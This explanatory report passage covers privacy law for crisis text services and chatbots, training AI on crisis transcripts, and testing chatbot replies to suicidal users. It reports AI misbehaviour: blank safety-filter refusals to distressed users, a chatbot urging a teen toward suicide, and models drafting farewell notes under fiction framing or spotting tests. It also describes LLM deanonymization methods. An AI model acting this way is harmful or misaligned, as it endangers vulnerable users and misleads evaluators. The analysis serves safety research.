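Chatbot users can usually delete a conversation more easily than texters can, because they have an account and a visible history. But if the chatbot keeps notes that carry over between conversations, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, a record that the user was suicidal may remain after the chat is deleted. Companies should explain whether deleting a chat also deletes these notes and, if they keep some for safety, how long they keep them.

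Human review affects trust differently in crisis services and chatbots. People who text a crisis service expect a person to read their messages, whereas many people confide in a chatbot because no person is there. OpenAI staff review possible Trusted Contact alerts. In 2025, Google warned Gemini users that human reviewers might read some of their chats, and that it could keep those chats, unlinked from their accounts, for up to three years even if users deleted their history. That year, Anthropic let Claude users choose whether to allow training on their chats. It kept chats for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days after deletion if they didn't.

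Warning users that other people may read their conversations could discourage some of them from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Hiding this would be worse, because users who learned of it from a news report would have reason to distrust everything else the company told them. As with crisis services, the best time to explain it is before an emergency, when the person sets up the account.

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. Someone who confided suicidal thoughts that June and then deleted the chat would have expected it to be gone within a month, but OpenAI had to keep it. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September. That November the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20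 million de-identified conversations. If one in 2,000 of them touched on suicide, the lawyers would have received 10,000 such conversations.

Crisis services' experience would not have predicted the order, because it had nothing to do with suicide. A crisis service is unlikely to face a copyright case over its transcripts, but a general-purpose chatbot stores confessions alongside recipes and homework, so a legal demand for one kind of conversation can include the others. A company could reduce this exposure by storing conversations flagged for suicide risk separately and asking courts to exclude them from samples. However, it would then have a list of suicidal users, which would need even stricter protection.

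### Which privacy laws apply

The US health-privacy law HIPAA covers health insurers, care providers who bill electronically, and companies that handle data on their behalf. A text service that bills nobody is usually not covered, though Americans often assume that HIPAA protects anything they say about their health. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not covered either, unless a hospital or other covered organisation supplies it to patients. Some 988 centres are probably covered, because they bill insurers or belong to larger health providers. The same message to 988 may therefore have different legal protection depending on the state it is sent from.

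Other US laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with Facebook and others for advertising. The Commission has much less power over non-profits. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers many organisations that HIPAA leaves out, including non-profits, and generally requires them to get consent before collecting or sharing more health data than they need to provide the service a person requested.

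The federal law on children's online privacy protects only children under 13, and Crisis Text Line states in its policy that it is exempt as a non-profit. Chatbot companies don't have that exemption, but the law applies to them only if their service is aimed at children or they know that a user is under 13.

Reierson notes that even under federal research ethics rules, a private organisation that studies data it already holds may have no legal duty to get consent. Universities have review boards, but a company analysing its own chats often needs no outside approval. Since 2023 Crisis Text Line has voluntarily sent its in-house research to a review board, and an AI company could do the same.

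European and British law is stricter. It treats health information as sensitive, so even a company that doesn't provide healthcare needs a specific legal ground to use it. Random Chaos argues that even visiting 113's website or clicking its chat button counts as health information. The law also applies to chatbot companies with users in Europe, but the legal ground that Shout relies on was written for confidential counselling and similar services. It is unclear whether a company could use it for a chatbot that mostly answers questions on other subjects.

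In US courts, a legal privilege can keep a patient's conversations with a therapist out of evidence. Conversations with volunteers at a crisis service are much less certain to be protected, and those with a chatbot have no established equivalent. OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that they should have a similar privilege. Until the law changes, a chatbot should not tell a suicidal user that a conversation is confidential in the way that therapy is.

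## Training AI on crisis conversations

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches a set of examples. Crisis services hold millions of possible examples, but whether training on them is justified depends largely on what the model will do. A model that gives supervisors a risk score may help future texters and never shows anyone text from old conversations, but a chatbot that writes replies could show users anything it has memorised.

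| Use | Likely benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting danger | Supervisors look sooner at the right conversation | The model repeats the service's past misjudgements |
| Simulating texters | New counsellors practise without hurting anyone | The simulated texter recounts a real person's story |
| Supporting counsellors | Less paperwork and quicker advice | Counsellors stop checking what the software suggests |
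| Tuning a chatbot's replies | Better answers for people who never contact a crisis service | The chatbot copies mediocre replies or reproduces private text |
| Unrelated commercial products | Income for the service | Texters' words are put to work for strangers, as with Loris |

Some of these uses don't require training on transcripts. The Canadian youth service Kids Help Phone holds one of the largest collections, and *FAIIR* (2024) describes a tool built on 780,000 of its conversations to help staff label each conversation by topic. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with Llama 3, a ready-made model from Meta, without further training. The model summarized each conversation in a few short phrases, and experts judged 81% of the phrases accurate. A search using these phrases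 was 70% accurate at finding conversations about bullying, compared with 25% for an analyst using keywords. Software still has to process the transcripts, but the model doesn't retain them.

### What real conversations add

The clearest gain from real data comes from a telephone hotline in Hangzhou, China. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection*, Deng, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on transcripts of 520 calls and tested it on 540 others. The model's F1 score for recognising high-risk callers rose from 0.720 to 0.886. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of high-risk callers found, and a perfect score is 1.

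A much larger model given only four example calls in its instructions scored 0.907, and two hotline operators reading the same transcripts scored 0.897. So training on real calls brought a small model close to a large one. This is useful to a service that wants to run a model on its own computers, but it gives an AI company with large models little reason to collect transcripts.

Recognising depression was an exception. Training raised the small model's score from 0.607 to 0.805, while no untrained model scored above 0.709. The hotline defines depression more strictly than people do in everyday speech, and the model learned that definition from the calls.

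Training on a few hundred conversations may provide much of the benefit of training on thousands. Low and colleagues trained a classifier that used a list of terms linked to suicide risk. On the measure described earlier, it ranked Crisis Text Line conversations correctly 74% of the time after training on 100 conversations, 80% after 300 and 86% after 4,000. A method that used the same terms without any training ranked them correctly 82% of the time.

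The same classifier reached 93% on Reddit posts, where it had to recognise which forum a post came from. Part of the gap may exist because that task is easier. Even so, a company that developed its detector on public posts could overestimate how well it would work in a real conversation.

Training a model on real crisis chats doesn't guarantee that it will detect risk well. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) used 3,309 chats from Sahar, an Israeli service, to distinguish people at imminent risk from others with suicidal thoughts. The model found 49% of the imminent cases, and 47% of its alarms were correct. It counted phrases from a list, so a newer method would probably do better.

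*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) compared an older and a newer method on 1,348 sessions from Germany's krisenchat. The newer method scored 89% and the older one 77% on the same kind of ranking measure that Low and colleagues used. Both learned from the same sessions, so the improvement came from the newer model, which had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text.

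None of these four studies trained one model on real conversations and an identical one on invented conversations, then tested both on new texters. That comparison would show most directly how much training on real conversations helps. There is reason to expect the two models to perform differently. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) used 900 invented crisis messages because real ones were unavailable, and 91% of them stated the danger explicitly. A message saying only that the texter is scared of what they might do would be unusual in that dataset.

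Labels are easier to replace. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) labeled 4,000 training examples by a vote of three language models, and training on those examples improved crisis detection by up to 5.7 percentage points.

Real transcripts may be most valuable for people whose language is scarce in other data. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) describes what its researchers believe is the first such classifier for Levantine Arabic. It notes that Sahar also answers in Arabic, but that Sahar's published analysis covered only Hebrew chats. In the United States, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief. They report in *EMPATH* that a model labelled a Black texter's message about grief and loneliness as "hopeful", apparently because it misread the dialect.

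### How invented texters differ from real ones

The same study compared the grief conversations with ones written by language models. The real conversations divided almost evenly among five patterns, including early relief, late recovery and distress that never eased. When one model wrote both sides in one go, 34% of conversations showed a steady fall from high distress, compared with 19% of the real ones. When separate models played the texter and the counsellor, 64% ended with high distress unresolved, partly because of the rule for ending conversations. Neither method reproduced the variety of the real conversations, though changing the instructions would change these figures.

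Invented counsellors were also vaguer than real ones. For example, a real volunteer offered a bereaved parent an online community for people in similar situations, while an invented one listed 988 and the emergency room.

*CounselTraj* (2026) found that invented clients rarely give short answers, reveal a lot early on and cooperate too readily. A trainee who has practised only with them may not know how to respond to someone who keeps typing "idk".

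Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared ten datasets and found that invented conversations often end plausibly, but that each message depends too little on the one before. A chatbot trained on these conversations might learn that people feel better towards the end without learning which replies help. The only fully real dataset came from peer support, so the comparison is indirect evidence about crisis conversations.

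Developers can make simulated texters more realistic without using transcripts. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) mentions an earlier simulator built from annotated hotline transcripts. The simulator in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) instead follows principles from experienced counsellors, including how clients resist or answer vaguely. A service should try the second approach first because it doesn't expose anyone's conversation.

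### What a transcript can't teach

A transcript records what the counsellor wrote but rarely whether it helped. A chatbot trained to continue transcripts will learn to write like a typical counsellor, including mistakes such as not asking about suicide.

A company could train only on conversations that texters rated highly, but most texters don't answer the survey, and high ratings partly reflect which texters were easier to help.

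Developers could also reward the model when the texter's next message sounds less distressed, but the model might learn to reassure people and stop asking questions, even about suicide. In the grief conversations, Gong and colleagues found that distress tended to fall slightly after reassurance, suggestions and information, and to rise slightly after questions. The rise doesn't mean questions are harmful, since people often answer them by describing something painful.

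Labels cause a similar problem for detectors. At Sahar, a chat counts as "imminent risk" if the volunteer and a supervisor decided to involve the police or the online child protection bureau. A model trained on that label learns to predict when staff intervene, which can differ from when someone is in danger. US centres have differed greatly in how often they send help, so a model trained at one centre would apply that centre's threshold at the others.

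Examples written by experts may be better for training a chatbot's replies than real crisis conversations. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's messages and a reference answer. The clinicians' answers met 98.7% of the weighted criteria, against 71.4% for the median of 25 AI models. Clinicians also wrote the criteria, which favors their answers, and the researchers built the collection to test models rather than train them. Still, a similar collection made for training would give the chatbot good answers to learn from without requiring texters' consent.

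### How a transcript without a name can identify someone

Ordinary details identify people when they occur together. Suppose a texter lives in an area of 500,000 people. She mentions that she is 17, that she has a twin and that she moved from abroad last year. If one resident in 80 is 17, half are female, one in 30 has a twin and one in 50 arrived last year, the expected number of people who fit is

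500,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/30 × 1/50 ≈ 2.

If she adds that her father drives an ambulance, probably nobody else fits the description. The calculation assumes the details are unrelated, which is never quite true, but it shows how quickly the number of matching people falls with each added detail. Removing her name and phone number would leave all these details in place.

Someone who knows the texter could recognise her at once. A stranger used to need hours of searching, which AI can now do. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model extracts the identifying details from a text, then an AI agent searches the web for people who match and checks each candidate against those details. This cost between $1 and $4 per person, so going through 10,000 transcripts at that price would cost at most $40,000.

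In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) identified 6 scientists from 24 interviews by matching projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 interviews and believe they identified 9 scientists, though they could not confirm every match.

Most teenagers would be harder to identify than scientists, who leave a public trail of papers. The same caution applies to *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which built 822 artificial interviews around public facts about real people. Even with names and similar items masked, at least one AI attacker identified 85.3% of the people in a sample. Instructing the models to respect privacy often stopped them from naming the person but not from working out who it was. A crisis service therefore shouldn't rely on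 an AI model's refusal to name people as a safeguard.

### How a model can repeat its training text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text. If a passage is unusual and appears several times, the model may learn it word for word and reproduce it when a user types something like its opening. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages, including a person's contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Researchers later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are much more likely to memorise passages that are repeated.

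*From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) warns of both dangers in research on diaries, where unique details accumulate over time. Frequent texters leave a similar record. Someone who tells the same story to ten counsellors puts ten versions of it into the training data, so the service's most frequent users may be the most exposed.

The privacy risk depends on what the model produces. A detector that returns only a score can't reproduce a message from its training data, although an attacker may sometimes work out whether a particular conversation was in that data. A chatbot or simulated texter produces free text that could include such messages, and developers can't check every sentence it might write.

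### Protections and their costs

Masking names is easy but protects people poorly. A stronger method is to rewrite the details that together identify someone. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) has a model look for phrases that a stranger could search for online, then makes details vaguer where they don't matter to the research. *Anonpsy* (2026) reorganises psychiatric case histories before rewriting them. Human raters scored the risk of recognising the patient in its versions at 1.54 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for a plain AI rewrite, though there were only 50 ratings of each. Vaguer text is less useful for training. If "my twin" becomes "a relative", the model can't learn why a counsellor suggested calling her.

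Secure research environments let approved people analyse transcripts without taking copies away. They also limit which models researchers can use. Low and colleagues analysed Crisis Text Line data with small models on their own computers, and sent only public Reddit posts to stronger models from OpenAI and Google. Keeping transcripts private also makes results harder to check. *Beyond Simulations* reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, but the researchers withheld the transcripts to protect users.

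Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data. A training method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

Differential privacy limits how much one texter's data can change the probability of ending up with any particular model. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the limit, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for cases outside it. Ignoring *δ*, including the texter can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely if *ε* is 1, but almost 3,000 times as likely if *ε* is 8. An attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour's conversations are in the data could, after studying the model, be at most 2.7% sure if *ε* is 1, but up to 97% sure if it is 8. Readers therefore can't judge how much protection differential privacy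 gives without knowing *ε*.

The guarantee's strength also depends on whether it covers a person or a single conversation. With an *ε* of 1 per conversation, someone with ten conversations has a total *ε* of 10, which is very weak protection.

Differentially private training usually limits how far each example can shift the model, then adds random noise. The noise most obscures rare patterns, such as those in conversations with people at imminent risk. Google's VaultGemma, a small general model trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. Differential privacy also doesn't stop staff with access to the original transcripts from reading them.

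Synthetic conversations can be shared without releasing real ones, but a generator trained on real transcripts can memorise them, and one trained without them produces the unrealistic texters described above. PsyDial, a Chinese dataset, is a compromise that keeps the real counsellors' messages and uses a model to rewrite the clients'. *CounselTraj* found that the rewritten clients behave much like invented ones. Counsellors also repeat clients' details back to them, so those details can remain in the counsellors' messages.

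Running the model on the service's own machines is often the best option for detection and staff support. Kids Help Phone chose Llama 3 partly because it allows this. No outside company then receives the text, and the service can switch the model off. But the service needs computers and skilled staff, and running the model itself doesn't mean it has asked texters for permission to use their conversations.

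### The arguments for and against training

Supporters of training on real crisis conversations can point out that people in crisis already write to chatbots in large numbers. If developers rely on invented conversations in which texters state their danger plainly, their systems may fail people who only hint at it, give one-word answers or write in a dialect the model misreads. In that case, refusing to use real conversations also does harm, though nobody can identify the people affected. Many texters might gladly let their conversations be used to help someone else, much as patients agree to take part in medical research.

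Opponents answer that nobody asked texters for their consent. *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, a petition by a former volunteer, argues that "artificial intelligence should not be harvested from these intimate, vulnerable, trusted conversations". Thomas and colleagues relied on krisenchat's terms of service for consent, although they left out children under 14. Even adults who are not in crisis may be told too little about what they are agreeing to. Li argues that the wording Anthropic showed its interviewees stressed the benefits of taking part and played down the risk of being identified.

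If texters suspect that their words will end up in a commercial product, some may leave out the facts a counsellor most needs. The product may also mainly benefit the company's customers and shareholders.

There seems to be no good survey of whether texters would allow AI to be trained on their conversations. The nearest evidence comes from interviews and an online survey in 2019 and 2020, in which Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues questioned 1,300 members of the public and 553 people who had sought help from Lifeline, an Australian crisis service. About a third opposed using AI and automation to collect information about users, and about half would be less likely to use the service if it introduced automation. Many assumed that machines would replace the counsellors, so their answers may be weak evidence of how they would view a detector working in the background. Crisis services could find out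 by asking former texters about each use separately.

The case for training on crisis conversations is strongest for detectors that stay inside the service, especially in languages that existing models handle badly. It is much weaker for tuning a general-purpose chatbot. Large models already detect risk well without such training, experts can write better example replies, and a system that writes free text to millions of people is the most likely to reveal private details from someone's conversation.

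### What AI companies do with their own users' chats

AI companies receive crisis conversations from their own users every day, so they don't need a crisis service to supply them. In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

By late 2025, OpenAI was training its models on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned this off or used a temporary chat. Google had similar terms for Gemini and warned users not to enter anything confidential. Anthropic asked Claude users whether to allow training on their chats, with the setting on by default. In December 2025, Meta also began using conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements, but said it would not do so with sensitive subjects such as health.

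None of these general terms kept conversations about suicide out of training. Anthropic's terms allowed it to use chats flagged for safety review for training even if the user had opted out, and a message about suicide could plausibly trigger a flag. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate health section in ChatGPT and promised not to train its main models on conversations there, but someone in crisis is likely to type into whichever chat is already open.

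A company could use its crisis-detection software to remove crisis chats from general training. Once the users are safe, it could ask them whether it may use the conversations to improve safety. The software would miss some chats, but this would still be far better than treating a setting that someone may never have noticed as permission.

### Deciding whether to train

Suppose an AI company offers to pay a crisis text service for 50,000 conversations to improve the company's chatbot's replies. The service could work through five questions.

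1. **Use.** Does the purpose help people in crisis, and would other data do? Better replies might help them. The company should first try examples written by clinicians, and show on new cases what they fail to teach.
2. **Consent.** Did the texters agree to this use when they were calm? Agreeing to the terms of service doesn't count, so the service would have to ask adults afterwards. At the earlier estimate of 43,000 consenting texters a year, and if 55% of them were adults, collecting 50,000 conversations at one per person would take about two years.
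3. **Protection.** Could someone identify a texter from the text or the model? The service should rewrite identifying details, then pay a team to try to re-identify a sample. Training should take place on computers that the service controls. Developers can also plant invented secrets in the training data and check whether the finished model repeats them.
4. **Reversibility.** What happens if a texter changes their mind? Deleting the transcript doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. The company would have to record which conversations it used, retrain without the withdrawn ones by a fixed date, and never publish the model for download, because nobody can recall copies.
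5. **Oversight.** Who can stop the project? An independent board that includes former texters should be able to end it and publish its reasons. The service should also check whether people disclose less after it announces the project.

Given these answers, the service should refuse to hand over the 50,000 existing conversations. It could offer a trial using conversations from a few hundred consenting adults, and compare the resulting chatbot with one trained only on clinicians' examples. If clinicians who don't know which chatbot wrote which reply see no clear difference, the company doesn't need the existing conversations.

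## Testing an AI system's responses to people in crisis

To test what a model writes to someone in crisis, researchers ask clinicians to compare two chatbots' replies, send models single questions, run scripted conversations, have people or other AI systems play the user, read real conversations, and follow users over time. The more realistic methods are slower and harder to repeat each time a company releases a model, so most published results come from the less realistic ones.

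### Single questions

In 2025 the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The questions covered five levels of risk. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and that none of the three chatbots directly answered any very high-risk question. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the three levels in between.

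The companies have since replaced those models. Researchers at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, repeated the test on newer models for *Beyond Simulations*. The table shows how often five systems answered directly.

| Model | Very low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 62% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 66% | 56% |
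| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 13% | 0% |
| Ash | 5% | 18% | 0% |

A good model should answer harmless questions and become more careful as the risk rises. GPT-5 followed that pattern, but GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. Ash looks safest only if every direct answer counts against a model, since it rarely answered even the most harmless questions. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would score just as well in the last column.

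Small changes in wording can also alter the result. On a different set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, the Chinese model Kimi K2 gave harmful responses 13% of the time. When the researchers added that the answer was for a presentation, the rate rose to 58%. With the same addition, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 29% to 23%. On two older tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests, every system scored close to 100%, so those tests no longer distinguish between current models.

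### Scripted conversations

In a scripted conversation, the user's messages are fixed in advance and the model writes the replies. Scienceline describes a 2025 study in which researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. None of the chatbots was rated adequate, 15 were rated marginal and 14 inadequate. To be rated adequate, a chatbot had to intervene properly, for example by suggesting a crisis line or insisting that the user seek immediate help.

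In October 2026, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported in TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. That matches the main finding of DistressBench, the collection of clinician-written conversations that Rein and colleagues at Scale AI published the same month. Of its 718 conversations, 299 contain a single user message and nearly all the others contain three. Three AI judges check the model's last reply against about ten criteria, which a clinician has weighted by importance:

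score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria.

The 25 models were good at avoiding harm and worse at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless replies and 98.2% of those for not moralising, but only 46% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action the clinician had asked for, such as naming a particular service.

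That is less alarming than the TIME headline. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed action and found that in 94.5% the model still pointed the user towards human help at some stage, though in most of these the help was incomplete or too general. If the same share applies to all the conversations with a missed action, which were 35.3% of recognised crises, the model offered no human help in about 2% of recognised crises. The 2% excludes conversations in which the model failed to recognise the crisis, where users may have fared worse.

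The scoring also favours long replies, even though a reply that satisfies the checklist can be far too long for someone who is panicking. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. The more successful counsellors at Crisis Text Line averaged about 16 words in their first replies.

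DistressBench also found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a safety filter. A benchmark that scores refusals as safe would have counted these blanks as successes. They occurred in 34% of conversations with an escalating, agitated user but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide.

The next version, Fable 5.1, returned far fewer blank replies and got a higher overall score. But in conversations where both versions replied, it scored slightly lower, 72.6% against 74.9%. A higher overall score can therefore hide a decline in the quality of the replies. Anthropic has since released a newer version.

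### People and AI systems playing the user

A person playing the user can react to what the chatbot writes, which a script can't do. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* covers an October 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, in which Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers to 25 popular chatbots in three scenarios, involving self-harm, sexual assault and substance use. One chatbot told a researcher posing as a suicidal teenager to go ahead with suicide. General-purpose chatbots failed to suggest appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots, which play a character, did worse on all five of the study's measures.

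The 75 conversations included only one attempt by each chatbot at each scenario. The 25% figure combines all three scenarios, so it is not a failure rate for suicidal teenagers. The researchers did not compare the chatbots with clinicians. Companies have since replaced many of the models.

In *New Sentio Research*, a joint study by Sentio University and UL Research Institutes, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients talking to the AI model OLMo-2-32b. Each client disclosed, one at a time, seven risk factors such as an earlier suicide attempt or hopelessness. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but only 14% of its 829 replies invited the user to keep talking. It was about one-sixth as likely to do so after the seventh disclosure as after the first. Only 41% of replies gave a specific resource such as a crisis line.

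The researchers describe this as withdrawal, but the user could still have written another message, and the study did not test whether real people stop writing when they aren't invited to continue. They chose OLMo because its training data and code are public, which lets others look for the cause. The model dates from April 2025 and was comparable to GPT-4o mini, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading models.

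Therapists' time is expensive, so other researchers have AI systems play the user. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 personas, 90 at some risk of suicide and ten at none. Each persona has two conversations with the chatbot. An AI judge then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care. A full test costs about $220, cheap enough to repeat with every release. The team has run it on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.

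The most useful published figures come from an earlier version with ten personas. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The chatbots missed possible risk in only 1.5% of the ratings. But in 53% they did not establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was safe at that moment, which 988 counsellors must ask about in every contact.

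The company Mpathic tested six major models with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk showed only indirectly or built up over a long conversation. GeekWire reports that clinicians scored every reply, so an AI judge's mistakes can't explain the result.

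The broadest comparison of older and newer models comes from Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that AI judges looked for. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, and connected users to human support more often than the older ones. The newer models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

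When a user presented the crisis as a writing task, newer models still wrote fiction that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway, and a test that only checks for a helpline number would pass that reply.

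Transluce also compared the apps that consumers use with the developer interface that most researchers test. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer. A company should still test the complete app, because filters, banners and stored memories can change what a user sees.

### Reading real conversations

Real users don't follow a persona, and they can do things that few test designers would think of. One person who wrote to Ash had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the person later used only the code, Ash's safety classifier did not react.

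For the audit in *Beyond Simulations*, an AI judge screened 20,000 randomly selected conversations with Ash from September and December 2025 and flagged 800. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians checked the other 344 and found that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

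Clinicians also read 600 random conversations to look for cases the judge had missed. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given resources in each.

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) calls the company's data reassuring, but notes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. An audit of transcripts can't identify suicidal users who never mention suicide. Ash's users also chose a mental health product, so they may write about their feelings more openly than someone using a general-purpose chatbot for homework.

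### Following users over time

None of these methods shows whether the user was safer a week later. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) discusses an often-repeated figure that only 16% of mental health interventions using chatbots like these have been rigorously tested for effectiveness. It also describes a review of 119 papers on possible harms, which found it unclear how often the harms occur and how they affect users.

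Evidence on suicidal users is scarcer still, because trials of mental health chatbots often exclude them. The 2025 trial of Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that reduced symptoms of depression, left out people who were actively suicidal. This protects participants, but a successful trial then provides little evidence about the users for whom a mistake would matter most.

### Results from companies with a stake in them

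OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

Anthropic's figures from December 2025 show how much results depend on the test method. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to nearly 99% of single messages with a clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. When it took over partway through real conversations that users had shared as feedback, it responded appropriately 70% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

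Companies that publish such results wrote the tests, decided what counts as a pass and chose when to publish. Transluce's study supports the companies' claim that newer models are better, and is stronger evidence than another company announcement. However, Transluce relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for anonymised information about how people use their chatbots. It published a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so readers can check what conditions it accepted.

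Outside benchmarks can involve commercial interests too. Spring Health, a mental health company, employs nearly all the researchers behind the VERA-MH benchmark and the clinicians who checked it. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) urges employers and policymakers to require the standard. Bentley and colleagues are more careful and warn against treating the benchmark as a comprehensive certification.

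### What the tests may get wrong

Simulated users have improved, but they still don't write quite like people. Early ones in VERA-MH sent several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Even after changes, clinicians rated the realism of their communication only 2.9 out of 5 on average. Clinicians also disagreed with the simulated users' intended level of suicide risk in 59 of 208 ratings, and in 53 of those they judged the risk to be lower.

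Clinicians agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. Researchers measure agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians reached 0.77 with VERA-MH's detailed form and 0.64 on DistressBench's individual criteria. But when Rein and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would send a reply and how safe it was, agreement was only about 0.05. A precise benchmark score may therefore hide that experts disagree about what a good reply is.

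AI judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, but they still missed 15% to 23% of the consensus ratings of "potentially very harmful". People should therefore check a sample of the replies that an AI judge passes as well as those it flags.

A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish test transcripts from real ones, though less reliably than people could. A simulated user who discloses a suicide plan in perfect prose is a strong sign of a test. Developers can make tests less obvious by using real users' writing habits, as Transluce did, and check whether failures are more common in real conversations than in tests. They should also keep some tests secret, because a company can train a model to do well on published ones.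 Rein and colleagues withheld half their conversations for this reason.

Counting referrals as help creates a different problem. In one of Ash's three failures, the user wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after they talked to it. The audit still counted the conversation as a failure because Ash gave no crisis resources. That is sensible for a strict safety check, but the count doesn't measure whether people felt better. The opposite mistake is likely to be more common, where a chatbot passes because it gave the 988 number, even if the person never reaches anyone.

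The tests also reward different things. The Sentio study counts an invitation to keep talking as good practice, while VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for encouraging people to rely on AI instead of human help. A reply can satisfy both tests by keeping the person talking while helping them reach someone else, but a company that optimises for only one score could easily make the other worse.

### What a test without failures can prove

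Suppose a company tests 300 conversations and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

This is called the rule of three. A system that passes all 300 tests could still fail about 1% of the time. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that roughly 1.2 million people a week show signs of a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. The table applies the rule to that number, counting one conversation per person.

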